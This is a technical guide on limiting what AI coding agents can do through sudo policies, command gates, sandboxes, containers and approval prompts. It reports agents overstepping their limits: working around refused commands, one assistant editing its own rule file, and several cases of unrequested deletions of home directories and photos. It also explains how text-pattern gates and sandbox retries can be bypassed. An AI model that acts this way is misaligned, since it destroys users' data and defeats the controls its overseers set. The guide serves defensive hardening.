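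Anthropic writes that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile", and refers users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on the text of the command. Cursor's *permissions.json reference* uses the heading "Not a security boundary" for both allowlists and plain-language instructions to the classifier.

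A rule against sudo is still useful when no attacker is involved, because an agent that copies a command from an error message will probably write it in the usual form, which the rule will match. The rule is weaker against an agent that keeps trying. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, most agents found another way after the standard commands failed. The account's own permissions therefore have to block the later attempts.

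### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the rule file can remove the rule that stopped it, even without bad intentions. One Hacker News commenter recalled a coding assistant that mistook a restriction for an oversight and changed its own configuration to get around it. The rules and any script that a hook runs therefore have to be stored where the agent can't write.

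Developers like to keep rules in the project so the whole team can share them, but the agent works there too and may be able to change them. Claude Code reads project rules from the `.claude` folder and treats that folder as protected, but `bypassPermissions` skips the prompts for writing to it. Codex's default sandbox makes an existing `.codex` folder in the workspace read-only. It also protects the user's personal rules, which are in the home directory, outside the workspace. Turning off the sandbox removes both protections.

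Cursor's sandbox protects sensitive configuration files too, but Cursor recommends asking the agent to edit `permissions.json`, for example to require approval for a certain kind of command. This is convenient, but users should read the edited file before relying on it.

In Claude Code, a rule that forbids edits to the rule file covers the built-in editing tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises in the shell. It doesn't cover a script that opens the file directly, so a firm guarantee against edits has to come from the operating system.

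On Unix-like systems, GitHub's *hooks reference* requires that root own the policy files for its Copilot agent and that no group or other user be able to write to them. This stops an agent with ordinary rights from changing the files, but an agent with passwordless sudo can still change them by acting as root. The files are then safe only if the gate stops every command that would use root, which text matching can't guarantee. Removing passwordless sudo from the agent's account makes them much safer.

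The people who write a repository shouldn't be able to grant themselves permissions. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them. The project's deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only add restrictions. Codex loads a project's rules only if the user trusts its `.codex` folder.

Organisation-managed rules also stop a developer who is tired of prompts or in a hurry from weakening the gate. In Claude Code, managed settings override user settings, project settings and command-line options. An administrator can deny sudo for everyone, disable `bypassPermissions` and make Claude Code ignore permission rules from any other settings. Managed settings also stop a mod from overriding a deny rule unless the organisation allows it. Codex also has a file in which administrators can enforce restrictive command rules. When a team defines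 its own Auto-review configuration, Cursor ignores the instructions in user and project files.

Managed rules miss the same kinds of commands as other text patterns, and each vendor's rules cover only its own harness. They also make extra work for developers who need a system package, who have to type the sudo command in an ordinary terminal or ask an administrator to change the policy. Developers who work alone can get some of the benefit by disabling `bypassPermissions` in their own settings file, which guards against turning it on impulsively later.

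### What a refusal should tell the agent

The model reads the refusal before it chooses its next command, so the wording can affect that choice. Harnesses differ in how much control they give rule writers over the wording. Snowflake, a data company, documents a hook system in which the agent sees "[Hook] Tool execution blocked:" followed by the hook's reason. A Cursor hook can return one message for the user and another for the agent, as the script in the bug report does. In Codex, rule writers can attach a justification to a rule, and OpenAI recommends including an alternative in it when the rule forbids a command.

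When the reviewer is a model, the harness determines what happens after a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells an agent whose request was denied to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven. The agent then took a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask in three. In Cursor, an agent can maintain that a command the classifier blocked should run, and Cursor then asks the user to decide.

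A bare "permission denied" is a poor refusal because it looks like the faults that agents routinely repair. A better message names the limit and makes clear that someone set it on purpose. It then suggests a remedy that doesn't need root, and tells the agent to stop and report if that remedy fails. A Codex rule for the Mac in the example could look like this:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["sudo"],
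    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "The owner has deliberately barred administrator commands. " +
        "You may check versions with pkgutil or install a prebuilt Homebrew bottle. " +
        "If that does not solve the problem, stop and report it.",
    match = ["sudo rm -rf /Library/Developer/CommandLineTools"],
    not_match = ["xcode-select --install"],
)
```

The last two lines are sample commands, and Codex checks when it loads the rule that the first matches and the second doesn't.

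The suggested remedy has to work without root. Updating the tools requires administrator rights, so a message that says "Update the tools instead" would send the agent back to sudo. A fixed justification also can't suit every sudo command, since the same advice would be useless to an agent trying to restart a service. A hook can choose its message to fit the command.

The instruction to stop and report is probably the most important part, because it worked in *Door's Locked, Try the Window* where a plain prohibition had failed. But the agents in those tests had the instruction from the start, and it may work less well in a refusal, when the agent has already chosen to use root.

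The rule can also specify what the report should contain. For the outdated tools, the developer needs the original error, the exact command the gate refused, and the results of the read-only checks. With these, the developer can decide in a minute whether to run the command by hand.

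## How gates restrict destructive removals

A rule against sudo doesn't protect a developer's own files, because deleting them doesn't require root. On Unix-like systems, a program can normally delete a file if it can write to the folder that holds it, and an ordinary user can write to nearly every folder in the home directory. This is true even of read-only files, and `rm -f` skips the confirmation prompt that `rm` would otherwise show for them.

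Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, describes a case in which file permissions protected only the system. In October 2025, Mike Wolak reported on Claude Code's issue tracker that the agent had run `rm -rf` from the root of the file system on Ubuntu. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for directories such as `/bin` and `/etc`, but every file the user owned was gone. According to Docker, Wolak had not turned off Claude Code's permission prompts.

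### What a gate can check before a deletion

A gate can most easily check whether a command is recursive (`-r`) and forced (`-f`), as Homebrew's deletion command is, but these options are a poor guide to the damage. `rm -rf node_modules` removes packages that one command can download again, while a plain `rm thesis.txt` may destroy the only copy. Other programs also delete files, such as `find` with its `-delete` action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode prompts the user before running that action, even if a rule such as `Bash(find *)` allows the program.

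The gate also has to determine which path the command will delete. Before `rm` starts, the shell replaces `~` with the home directory, variables with their values and `*` with the matching names. The gate has only the text the agent wrote, so it has to predict these replacements. If the variable `DIR` is empty, for example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything under the root of the file system that the account can delete. A folder that appears to be inside the project may also be a link to somewhere else.

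Once the gate has the real path, it can check whether the target is inside the project. It has to compare whole folder names, because `/home/ana/app-old` starts with the same characters as `/home/ana/app` but is a different folder. It can also check the target against a list of protected directories that agents rarely need to delete.

The hardest check to automate is whether anyone could restore the contents, because that depends on backups and repositories that don't appear in the command.

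### Claude Code's rules for `rm` and `rmdir`

Anthropic's *permission modes*, which covers Claude Code versions up to at least 2.1.311, describes a check for `rm` and `rmdir` commands that target "critical paths". These include the root of the file system, any directory directly below it, the home directory, and the working directory and all its parents. On Windows, they also include drive roots and their top-level folders. No allow rule or hook can pre-approve a removal that Claude Code recognises as targeting one of these paths.

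The list is short and includes `/Library` but not `/Library/Developer/CommandLineTools`, so the check wouldn't stop Homebrew's deletion command in `bypassPermissions` mode. It includes `~/Documents` only when the agent is working somewhere inside that folder.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about a critical-path removal, and in `dontAsk` mode it refuses the removal. In `bypassPermissions` mode and in auto mode, where a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user, Claude Code shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately refuses any further critical-path removals until the user sends a new message. Users can turn off the prompt in `bypassPermissions` mode, but Anthropic advises doing so only in an isolated environment whose contents they are willing to lose.

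In auto mode, the classifier used to decide on these removals, according to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Now, by default, a person has to approve them. This seems sensible, because the earlier edition describes the check as a guard against "model error", and the classifier is also a model.

Claude Code treats some other commands as critical because it can't tell what they would delete. One is `rm` on a wildcard directly under a variable, as in the `DIR` example. The agent can rewrite it as `rm -rf "${DIR:?}"/*`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty. Claude Code also looks for `rm` in subshells and in short scripts passed to `bash -c`. If the shell might read a command differently than Claude Code did, Claude Code handles the command like a critical-path removal, even if it found no `rm`.

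Deletions elsewhere depend on the mode. In `acceptEdits` mode, `rm` runs without a prompt on most paths inside the working directory. In auto mode, the classifier's default rules block the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. They also block a recursive forced delete if its target is a variable never assigned in the conversation. The agent can then retry with the full path written out, so the classifier can evaluate the actual target.

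Before a command such as `rm -rf`, Claude Code also runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether the project has uncommitted work. This is a rough test of whether anyone could restore the files. It can miss important files, such as a local database, because `git status` normally leaves out ignored files.

The rules for PowerShell, the Windows command shell, are stricter. In every mode, Claude Code refuses to run `Remove-Item` on the home directory, a system path, or any target that ends in a wildcard, without asking the user.

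Anthropic warns that the `rm` check can miss commands. For example, according to *Compare Versions*, a mirror of Claude Code's changelog, Claude Code once did not block `rm -rf $HOME` as dangerous if the variable's value ended in a slash. `/home/ana/` and `/home/ana` are the same directory, but the check evidently treated them differently.

### December 2025: the home directory among the targets

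The following three incidents each tested one check. Users reported all three themselves, and news sites and other companies then retold their accounts.

In a Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a user describes asking Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Claude later read the log and identified the command that had done the damage, in an explanation that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog:

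```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three targets are ordinary project folders, but the shell expands the fourth to the user's home directory. According to Docker, the losses included the Desktop and Documents folders and the Mac's stored passwords, and the files could not be recovered because the solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space. Nobody has established why the agent added `~/`.

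A gate that expands every target and compares it with a list of protected directories would have caught this command. A text rule against commands that begin with `rm -rf ~` would have missed it, because `tests/` comes first. Claude Code's current check covers the home directory, so it should now prompt or refuse.

Docker also describes an issue from November 2025 in which the agent had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When it tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell expanded `~` to the real home directory. The agent meant to delete only the stray folder, so a gate that relied on its description of the command would have approved it. The gate has to check the path as the shell will expand it.

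### August 2026: a variable that still held the wrong path

The developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to build a mechanism that would give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and clean it up afterwards, because agents kept filling his disk with temporary files. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) wrote that Claude had tested the sandbox it was building by running `rm -rf` on his home directory.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test of whether a safeguard would recognise `/tmp` and the home directory as dangerous targets. The safeguard recognised both, but the clean-up step after the test used the same variable name and deleted the home directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late.

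A simplified reconstruction, not the actual code, could look like this:

```bash
target="$HOME"
is_dangerous "$target" && echo "test passed"

# clean up after the test
rm -rf "$target"
```

The safeguard works in this example, but the `rm` command on the last line doesn't use it. Checking immediately before the deletion that the variable held a path inside the test's own temporary folder would have prevented the loss. A check for empty variables would not have helped, because the variable contained a valid path.

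The script itself must contain the check, because a gate might receive only a command such as `bash test.sh`. A script can also store the temporary folder's path in a dedicated `readonly` variable, so that bash reports an error if later code tries to reassign it.

Tom's Hardware suspects that an automatic switch to a weaker model contributed. Anthropic's harness had moved the session from Claude Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8 because it classified the script as risky. The stronger model might have detected the reused name, but nobody has shown that it would have.

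### September 2026: links that a script followed

In a since-deleted Reddit post, a user said Claude Code had destroyed 48,218 files while rebuilding a test environment. The user had given it eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data, and the first ten went well. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the instructions were to work on copies and leave the originals alone.

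Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* describes an agent that used its own Python script to clean up an old test environment. The environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations, in this case the user's live files. The script was written to avoid following symbolic links, but a junction is a different kind of link, so the script followed the junctions and deleted what it found. Within 103 seconds it had deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 were meant to be deleted.

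Resolving each folder's real location before entering it, and skipping any folder outside the test environment, would have prevented the loss. Checking only for symbolic links was not enough, because Python's usual test for them returns false for a junction. Python 3.12 added a separate test for junctions.

The command gate was unlikely to catch this because the command was a Python program with no `rm` in it. Claude Code's built-in file tools resolve junctions before applying the user's rules, but the agent's script didn't use those tools. A sandbox would have protected only files outside the folders where the agent may write.

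### Making deletion reversible

Blocking and recovery reduce different parts of the risk:

expected loss = chance that a wrong deletion runs × value of what nobody can restore.

A permission gate makes destructive deletions less likely, but only the ones it detects. Keeping a backup reduces how much could be lost, whichever program deletes the original, as long as the agent can't delete the backup too.

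The simplest way to make deletions recoverable is a trash directory. In tamnd's Hacker News thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one commenter blocks every `rm -rf` with a hook and mentions people who make `rm` move files to the trash. Moving a folder on the same disk is quick and easy to undo. But it doesn't free space, which was the purpose of Guillemot's clean-up, so someone still has to empty the trash. Another commenter asks whether the hook would catch a deletion written in Python. It probably wouldn't, and a replacement for `rm` has the same weakness.

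According to Docker, Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos through terminal commands, so the photos never reached the Mac's Trash. He got them back because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

A snapshot records the state of a whole file system. Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take one almost instantly because they store only later changes. A commenter in tamnd's thread suggests taking a snapshot before each approved change, and points out that the agent must not be able to delete the snapshots. Deleting them normally requires root, so a ban on sudo helps protect the snapshots, though not the original files. Snapshots on the same disk are still lost if the disk fails.

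Version control protects committed files, but a local repository can be deleted along with the project. In the junction case, the script deleted the stored file contents and history from the `.git` folder. The index still listed 7,221 paths, but git could no longer recover their contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) distinguishes a local repository from an independent backup. Pushing to a remote server creates a separate copy, though not of uncommitted or ignored files. An agent that can force-push may also overwrite the remote history, which is one reason to restrict that command too.

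Backups cover files that git doesn't. With a daily backup, a developer loses at most about a day's work. Guillemot had no daily backup and pieced most of his data together from git, the package manager Nix and session logs. The backup also has to be somewhere a mistaken `rm` can't reach. A commenter in tamnd's thread had heard of people who deleted their backups too, because the network drive that held them was mounted when they ran the command. Claude Code now treats recursive `rm` commands on many mounted drives like critical-path removals, but disconnecting the drive is more reliable.

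Deleted files can be recovered only if someone notices the loss before the trash is emptied or the old backups expire, and restoring hundreds of gigabytes can take hours. Restoring the files also can't undo what happens in the meantime, such as a failed build on a machine that other people depend on. A developer therefore needs a gate to stop the few deletions that would be disastrous, as well as copies to recover from the many that gates don't detect.

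### Why reinstalling a tool doesn't restore it

Restoring a deleted system tool from a copy brings back the same version and settings, but reinstalling it may not, so an agent can be wrong to treat a tool as safe to delete just because anyone can download it again. For example, if a project builds only with version 14.3 of the Command Line Tools and Apple's installer supplies a newer version, the build may still fail after reinstallation. The developer could look for the old version on Apple's website, but only if they know which version they had.

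On Linux, removing a package can also remove other packages that depend on it. Reinstalling the first package doesn't bring the others back. Any changes the user made inside the tool's directory are lost too.

Renaming the old `CommandLineTools` directory is safer than deleting it, because one command can restore the original name if the new installation fails. Someone with administrator rights could rename the directory, install the new tools, test the build and only then delete the old copy. The tools are unavailable during the installation, as they are after a deletion.

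### Decisions for four common deletions

A gate could apply these checks as follows.

| Target | Check first | Decision | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build folder in the project | No link leads outside the project, and the build can recreate everything in it | Allow | The project's own clean command |
| File outside the project | The full path, who created it and whether another copy exists | Ask | Move it to the trash |
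| Home directory | Nothing further | Refuse | Name the specific folders that should go |
| System toolchain | The installed version and the less invasive remedies | Refuse, and let a person decide | Rename it, install the replacement, then delete the old copy |

Deleting the build folder is the only removal in the table that should run without a person's approval, but the folder's name alone doesn't show that it is safe to delete. A developer may have put the only copy of some test results in a folder called `build`. A cautious gate could allow the deletion only if the agent created the folder during the same session or the project's settings list it as disposable.

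For a file outside the project, the prompt should show the expanded path. A developer will recognise `/Users/ana` immediately but would have to work out what `"$target"` contains.

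## Limits set by the operating system

A command gate examines a command before it runs, while the kernel checks what the program does as it runs. If a script tries to delete a thousand files, the kernel checks each deletion against the permissions of the user the script runs as and any other limits on the process. The outcome doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the command.

Root bypasses most of these checks. On macOS, however, System Integrity Protection stops even root from changing core folders such as `/System`. It doesn't cover the Command Line Tools, so the kernel will let an agent with passwordless sudo delete them. The limits below either keep the agent from becoming root or restrict what its commands can access.

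### Sudo policy

The simplest limit is to require a password for sudo. Raspberry Pi OS, the Linux system for Raspberry Pi computers, used to allow passwordless sudo by default. Raspberry Pi turned it off in a security update because anyone with access to the computer could perform administrator actions from an ordinary account. A coding agent running in that account could also perform those actions without a password.

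A password requirement stops an agent that doesn't have the password, unless the agent shares a session in which sudo authentication is still cached. Setting `timestamp_timeout` to zero makes sudo require the password every time, and running `sudo -k` immediately clears the current session's cached authentication.

The policy can also make an exception for a command that a project often needs. On a Linux machine, the entries for a user called ana could look like this:

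```
Defaults:ana timestamp_timeout=0
ana ALL=(root) ALL
ana ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/apt-get install jq
```

Ana, or an agent in her account, can install jq without a password because sudo applies the last matching entry. Running any other command as root requires her password each time. If she deleted the second line and no other entry covered her, sudo would allow only the jq installation.

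The exception is narrow because it lists the arguments. An entry with only `/usr/bin/apt-get` would let the agent install or remove any package. An entry for a script in the project folder would be worse, since the agent could edit the script and then run it as root. Permitting everything except `rm` doesn't work either, because many other programs can delete files.

None of this protects the files in ana's home directory, which the agent can change without sudo. A password requirement also interrupts legitimate work, such as installing a system library or restarting a service. In the Cursor forum thread *Can not provide sudo password to agent*, an Ubuntu user reported that the agent failed at anything that required sudo. When asked how severe the fault was, the user answered "Yes - Cursor is unusable". Another thread, *Agent Terminal*, describes the same problem with any command that waits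 for input.

A reply in that second thread explains how to set up an askpass helper, a program that gives sudo the password when there is no terminal. A helper that opens a dialog requires a person to enter the password, but one that reads the password from a file gives the agent passwordless sudo again.

### A password box outside the agent's control

*Omarchy Bets Its Future on AI Agents* (Rudra, 2026) describes Omarchy as a Linux distribution whose fourth version treats AI agents as part of the system. The website Starry Hope tried a release candidate of Omarchy 4.5 with Claude Code on 2 November 2026. When Claude tries to install a system package, Omarchy shows the command in a password box and waits for the user to type the password. Claude can't enter the password itself because it doesn't know it.

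Starry Hope also had Claude add a rule to its own notes file requiring it to tell the user before running any command that needs root. Claude follows such rules, but the guide points out that nothing forces it to. The password box works even if Claude ignores the rule. However, Omarchy has a Passwordless Sudo setting that lets sudo run commands without a password, and the guide advises leaving it off.

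Changes in the home folder never open the box, so in auto mode, which the guide used, only the classifier model checks them. Omarchy's snapshots can roll back packages and system files but not the home folder, so Starry Hope had Claude put the settings folders under version control. The box also shows only the command. If the command is `sudo bash fix.sh`, the user has to open the script to see what it will do as root.

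In *cc-sudo*, a small open-source project, yasyf describes a similar tool for the Mac. It shows the exact command in a Touch ID prompt, and a tap on the fingerprint sensor runs that one command as root and returns its output to the agent. If the user declines, the agent receives a specific exit code, so it can report the refusal or try something else instead of waiting for a password. The user doesn't have to give the agent lasting sudo access.

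### A separate account for the agent

A developer can also give the agent its own account without administrator rights. On a Mac, the agent then can't use sudo even if it knows the account's password, because only administrator accounts can use sudo by default. On Linux, the developer keeps the account out of the sudo policy and out of groups with equivalent power. The `docker` group is usually one of these, because its members can control a background service that runs as root.

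A separate account protects the developer's personal files as well as the system. In the December 2025 case, the agent ran `rm` on `~/`. If the agent had been running under its own account, that command would have deleted the agent's home directory instead of the developer's. But files the developer shares with the agent's account are still at risk, and the agent may be able to read others if their permissions are loose.

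A second account is inconvenient because the agent has no access to the developer's projects, keys, logins or language installations until someone shares them or sets them up again. One account may not be able to change files that the other creates. On a Mac, Homebrew's folders usually belong to the account that installed it, so the agent can't add packages there.

According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, Codex on Windows runs commands as a separate user with reduced rights, called CodexSandboxOffline. The developer continues to work in their usual account.

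### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

A sandbox limits individual commands without requiring a new user account. The command still runs under the developer's account, but the operating system lets it write only to certain folders and restricts its network access. Every program the command starts inherits these limits.

On macOS, both Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, a part of the system that checks a process against a profile of permitted operations. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which starts a command with its own view of the file system. Vaughan's example bubblewrap command for Codex mounts the whole file system read-only, then mounts the current folder again as writable. Codex adds seccomp, a kernel filter that blocks selected system calls. In November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) still described a Linux version that used Landlock, another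 kernel feature, to limit file access. OpenAI switched to bubblewrap in version 0.115.

The table gives the defaults in Anthropic's documentation and in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added | Workspace, which includes temporary directories such as `/tmp` |
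| Network | Through a proxy that checks each host; none allowed at first | Off |
| When the sandbox blocks a command | Claude may retry it outside the sandbox | Codex asks for approval to run it outside |

Sudo doesn't get a command out of the sandbox. On Linux, sudo depends on a file attribute called setuid, which makes a program run with its owner's rights, here root's. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* explains that Codex sets a flag on the process that makes setuid programs fail. Bubblewrap sets the same flag. Sudo therefore can't run a sandboxed command as root, even if sudo's policy requires no password. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile applies whichever user the process runs as, so even a command running as root would be confined to the same folders.

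An older edition of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists system binaries and the shell's configuration files among the things a sandboxed command cannot modify. The sandbox would also have limited the damage in Guillemot's case, where a test script deleted his home directory, because the script would have inherited the sandbox's limits. `rm` could then have deleted only files in the project and other writable folders.

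Within those folders, the sandbox doesn't stop a command from deleting the developer's work. It does protect some configuration files there. For example, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its own settings and hooks. By default, sandboxed commands can also read nearly the whole computer, including stored keys.

#### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow the permission rules instead. Hooks also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

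Retries leave a larger gap in the protection of the Command Line Tools. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside the sandbox with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. The usual permission modes apply, so the retry runs without a prompt in `bypassPermissions` mode. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. If sudo requires no password, an agent in `bypassPermissions` mode could fail to delete the tools inside the sandbox and then delete them outside it.

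Users can close this gap with strict sandbox mode, which makes Claude Code ignore the parameter. They should also make it stop if the sandbox can't start, because by default it then runs commands without one:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic, some of the sandbox's protections work only in recent versions of Claude Code, so users should keep it up to date.

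#### Work that the sandbox prevents

Many ordinary tools need something outside the sandbox. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database clients can't connect to a server, because they ignore the sandbox's proxy. On macOS, git can't reach a remote repository over SSH, and command-line tools such as `gh` and `terraform` may fail to verify a secure connection. Homebrew installations also fail, because they write to Homebrew's own folders, which are outside the sandbox.

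Users can permit another folder or host and keep the command in the sandbox. They can also exclude a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. If the excluded command runs a script in the project, Claude can edit the script first. Anthropic warns users against permitting writes to directories that hold programs the shell runs by name, such as Homebrew's. An agent that can write there could replace a program that the developer later runs outside the sandbox.

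Codex has a newer way to adjust the limits to the task. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that combine file and network rules. A developer could use a read-only profile while the agent inspects a project and another profile when it needs to edit.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives the agent a file system of its own, often with root access, so it can install system packages there without touching the developer's. Whether root in the container is also root on the host depends on the setup. Linux identifies users by number, and root is 0. A container can translate these numbers:

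number on the host = start of the assigned range + number in the container.

If the range starts at 100,000, root in the container is user 100,000 on the host, an account with no special rights. By default, Docker on Linux doesn't translate user numbers, so root in the container is also user 0, or root, on the host, although Docker removes some of its powers and hides most of the host's files. If the developer mounts a host folder as writable, root in the container can change files in it, even those owned by the host's root.

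A virtual machine isolates the agent further because it has its own kernel. The agent can be root there, and can even ruin the virtual machine's operating system, without gaining any rights on the host. Anthropic calls a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation among the options it compares. On a Mac, Docker runs its Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so root in a container isn't root on macOS.

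Neither option protects a project folder that the agent can write to. Access to `/var/run/docker.sock`, the special file through which Docker accepts commands, can also undo the separation. Anthropic warns that this access effectively gives access to the host.

Isolation also stops the agent from doing useful work on the host. An agent in a Linux container can't repair a Mac's compiler or build a Mac application. Someone also has to supply the project's dependencies and decide which keys the container should hold. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex installs the dependencies in a setup phase that has network access and any secrets it needs. The agent then works without the secrets and, by default, offline. Because the dependencies are installed first, the agent encounters fewer missing packages.

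The built-in sandboxes don't always work inside a container, because bubblewrap needs kernel features that the container may block. In that case, OpenAI suggests relying on the container and turning off Codex's sandbox.

### Why harnesses refuse to start as root

Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime for unattended sessions without prompts. The runtime applies the same mechanisms as the built-in sandbox to everything Claude Code runs. Anthropic also tells users to run the process as an ordinary user in these environments, since Claude Code normally won't start as root with prompts turned off.

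The refusal makes sense because each setting removes a different check. Without prompts, nobody reviews most commands, and an agent running as root gets no "permission denied" errors on system files. In Wolak's case, those errors kept the agent's `rm -rf` from deleting the operating system. If he had started the session as root, the command could have deleted that too.

A bug from early 2025 shows that the harness can do damage as root without any decision by the model. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Code, users reported on GitHub that its automatic updater had made their computers unstable or unusable. According to Techzine's *Bug in Claude Code led to faltering hardware*, this happened where people had installed the tool with root privileges, which allowed the faulty update commands to change normally restricted system directories. Some users had to start a separate rescue system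 to repair the permissions. Anthropic removed the commands and published a troubleshooting guide.

A July 2025 version of that guide explains how to recover from such damage. Its example is a pair of sudo commands that make the user the owner of everything in `/usr`, including the sudo program, and give them write access. Sudo works only if root owns its file and the file has the setuid attribute, so after the change it exits with an error and the user can't use it to repair the ownership. Anthropic tells the user to restart in recovery mode, open a root shell, give `/usr` back to root and restore the setuid attribute on sudo and several other programs. If recovery mode doesn't work, the user has to start the computer from a USB stick.

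A developer may first use sudo to fix a small installation error, much as an agent might. Anthropic has since reduced the need for sudo when installing Claude Code. The current installer writes only to folders in the user's home directory, and in its setup instructions Anthropic tells people not to install Claude Code through npm with sudo. People who install it with a Linux package manager such as apt have to run updates themselves, because the updates need administrator rights.

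### The Command Line Tools deletion under each limit

Suppose again that a developer asks an agent to install a Homebrew package on a Mac with outdated tools, and the agent runs `sudo rm -rf /Library/Developer/CommandLineTools`. The table covers the case where the command gate lets the command through and Homebrew has a bottle of the package, so the installation doesn't need a compiler.

| Limit | Result of the deletion command | What could still let it through | Effect on the requested installation |
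|---|---|---|---|
| None, with passwordless sudo | Deletes the tools | Nothing stops it | None |
| Password every time | Sudo stops | The user types the password | None |
| Only named commands as root | Sudo refuses | A permitted command that can delete files | None |
| cc-sudo, with no passwordless sudo | Sudo stops; the agent can request the deletion through cc-sudo | The user approves it | None |
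| Separate account without administrator rights | Sudo refuses | The agent has an administrator's password | Fails if Homebrew belongs to the developer's account |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Fails inside the sandbox | A retry outside it, unless strict mode is on | Needs access to Homebrew's folders and download hosts |
| Codex's sandbox | Fails inside the sandbox | An approved request to run it outside | Needs approval to leave the sandbox |
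| Linux container | Finds no such directory | A connection to the host that accepts commands | Can't install the package on the Mac |
| macOS virtual machine | Deletes only the virtual machine's copy | A connection to the host that accepts commands | Installs the package only in the virtual machine |

For this task, requiring a password barely inconveniences the developer. Installing a Homebrew bottle doesn't need root, so the agent can finish the job, and only the deletion has to wait for a person. A developer who also wants to protect personal files has to add a sandbox or a separate account and spend some time making Homebrew work with it.

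If Homebrew has no bottle (a prebuilt binary) for a package, the agent has to build the package from source and can't finish without newer tools. Under most of these limits, somebody then has to approve the tool update or do it in System Settings. An agent in a macOS virtual machine could update or replace the tools by itself, and if it broke them, the developer could restore an earlier copy of the machine.

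## Approval prompts, autonomy and unrequested changes

When a gate or sandbox stops a sudo command, the developer often gets an approval prompt and decides whether the command runs. The prompt can prevent an unrequested change only if the developer reads it and recognises the problem. Each prompt also interrupts the developer's work, so if a harness requires approval for every action, the developer may start approving without reading, and the prompts can end up giving little protection.

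### When a prompt is worth the interruption

A prompt costs the time it takes to read it, answer it and return to other work. In exchange, the developer may stop a command they didn't want. Asking is better than letting the command run when

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the command is unwanted, q is the chance that the reviewer catches an unwanted command, L is the loss if it runs and c is the cost of the interruption.

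The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of an agent's sudo commands are unwanted, the developer catches half of those at the prompt, a bad command takes two hours to repair and each prompt takes half a minute. The prompt then saves an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × 120 = 3 minutes, six times as long as it takes, so the harness should ask. Now suppose the command runs the project's tests and the chance that it is unwanted is only 0.01%, with the other numbers unchanged. The prompt then saves an expected 0.006 minutes, or about a third of a second, so the harness should run the tests without asking.

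With these numbers, the sudo prompt isn't worthwhile if q is below about 8%. In that case, the harness could still refuse the command rather than run it without asking.

The rule treats each prompt separately, but prompts affect each other. If answering dozens of questions about tests makes the developer less attentive, each one also lowers q for a later sudo prompt, so an unnecessary prompt does more harm than taking up half a minute.

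### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a decline in attention among people who must approve many prompts. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand is unwanted, a perfectly careful developer approves 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but a user may reject a plan just to adjust it.

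In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

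In the sudo example, a reviewer who catches 17% of unwanted commands saves an expected 1.02 minutes per prompt, about twice the time the prompt takes, but one who catches 5% saves only 0.3 minutes, less than the prompt takes. Reviewer fatigue alone can therefore turn a worthwhile prompt into a waste of time.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people probably read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and some of the decline may reflect differences between testers who had longer sessions and those who didn't.

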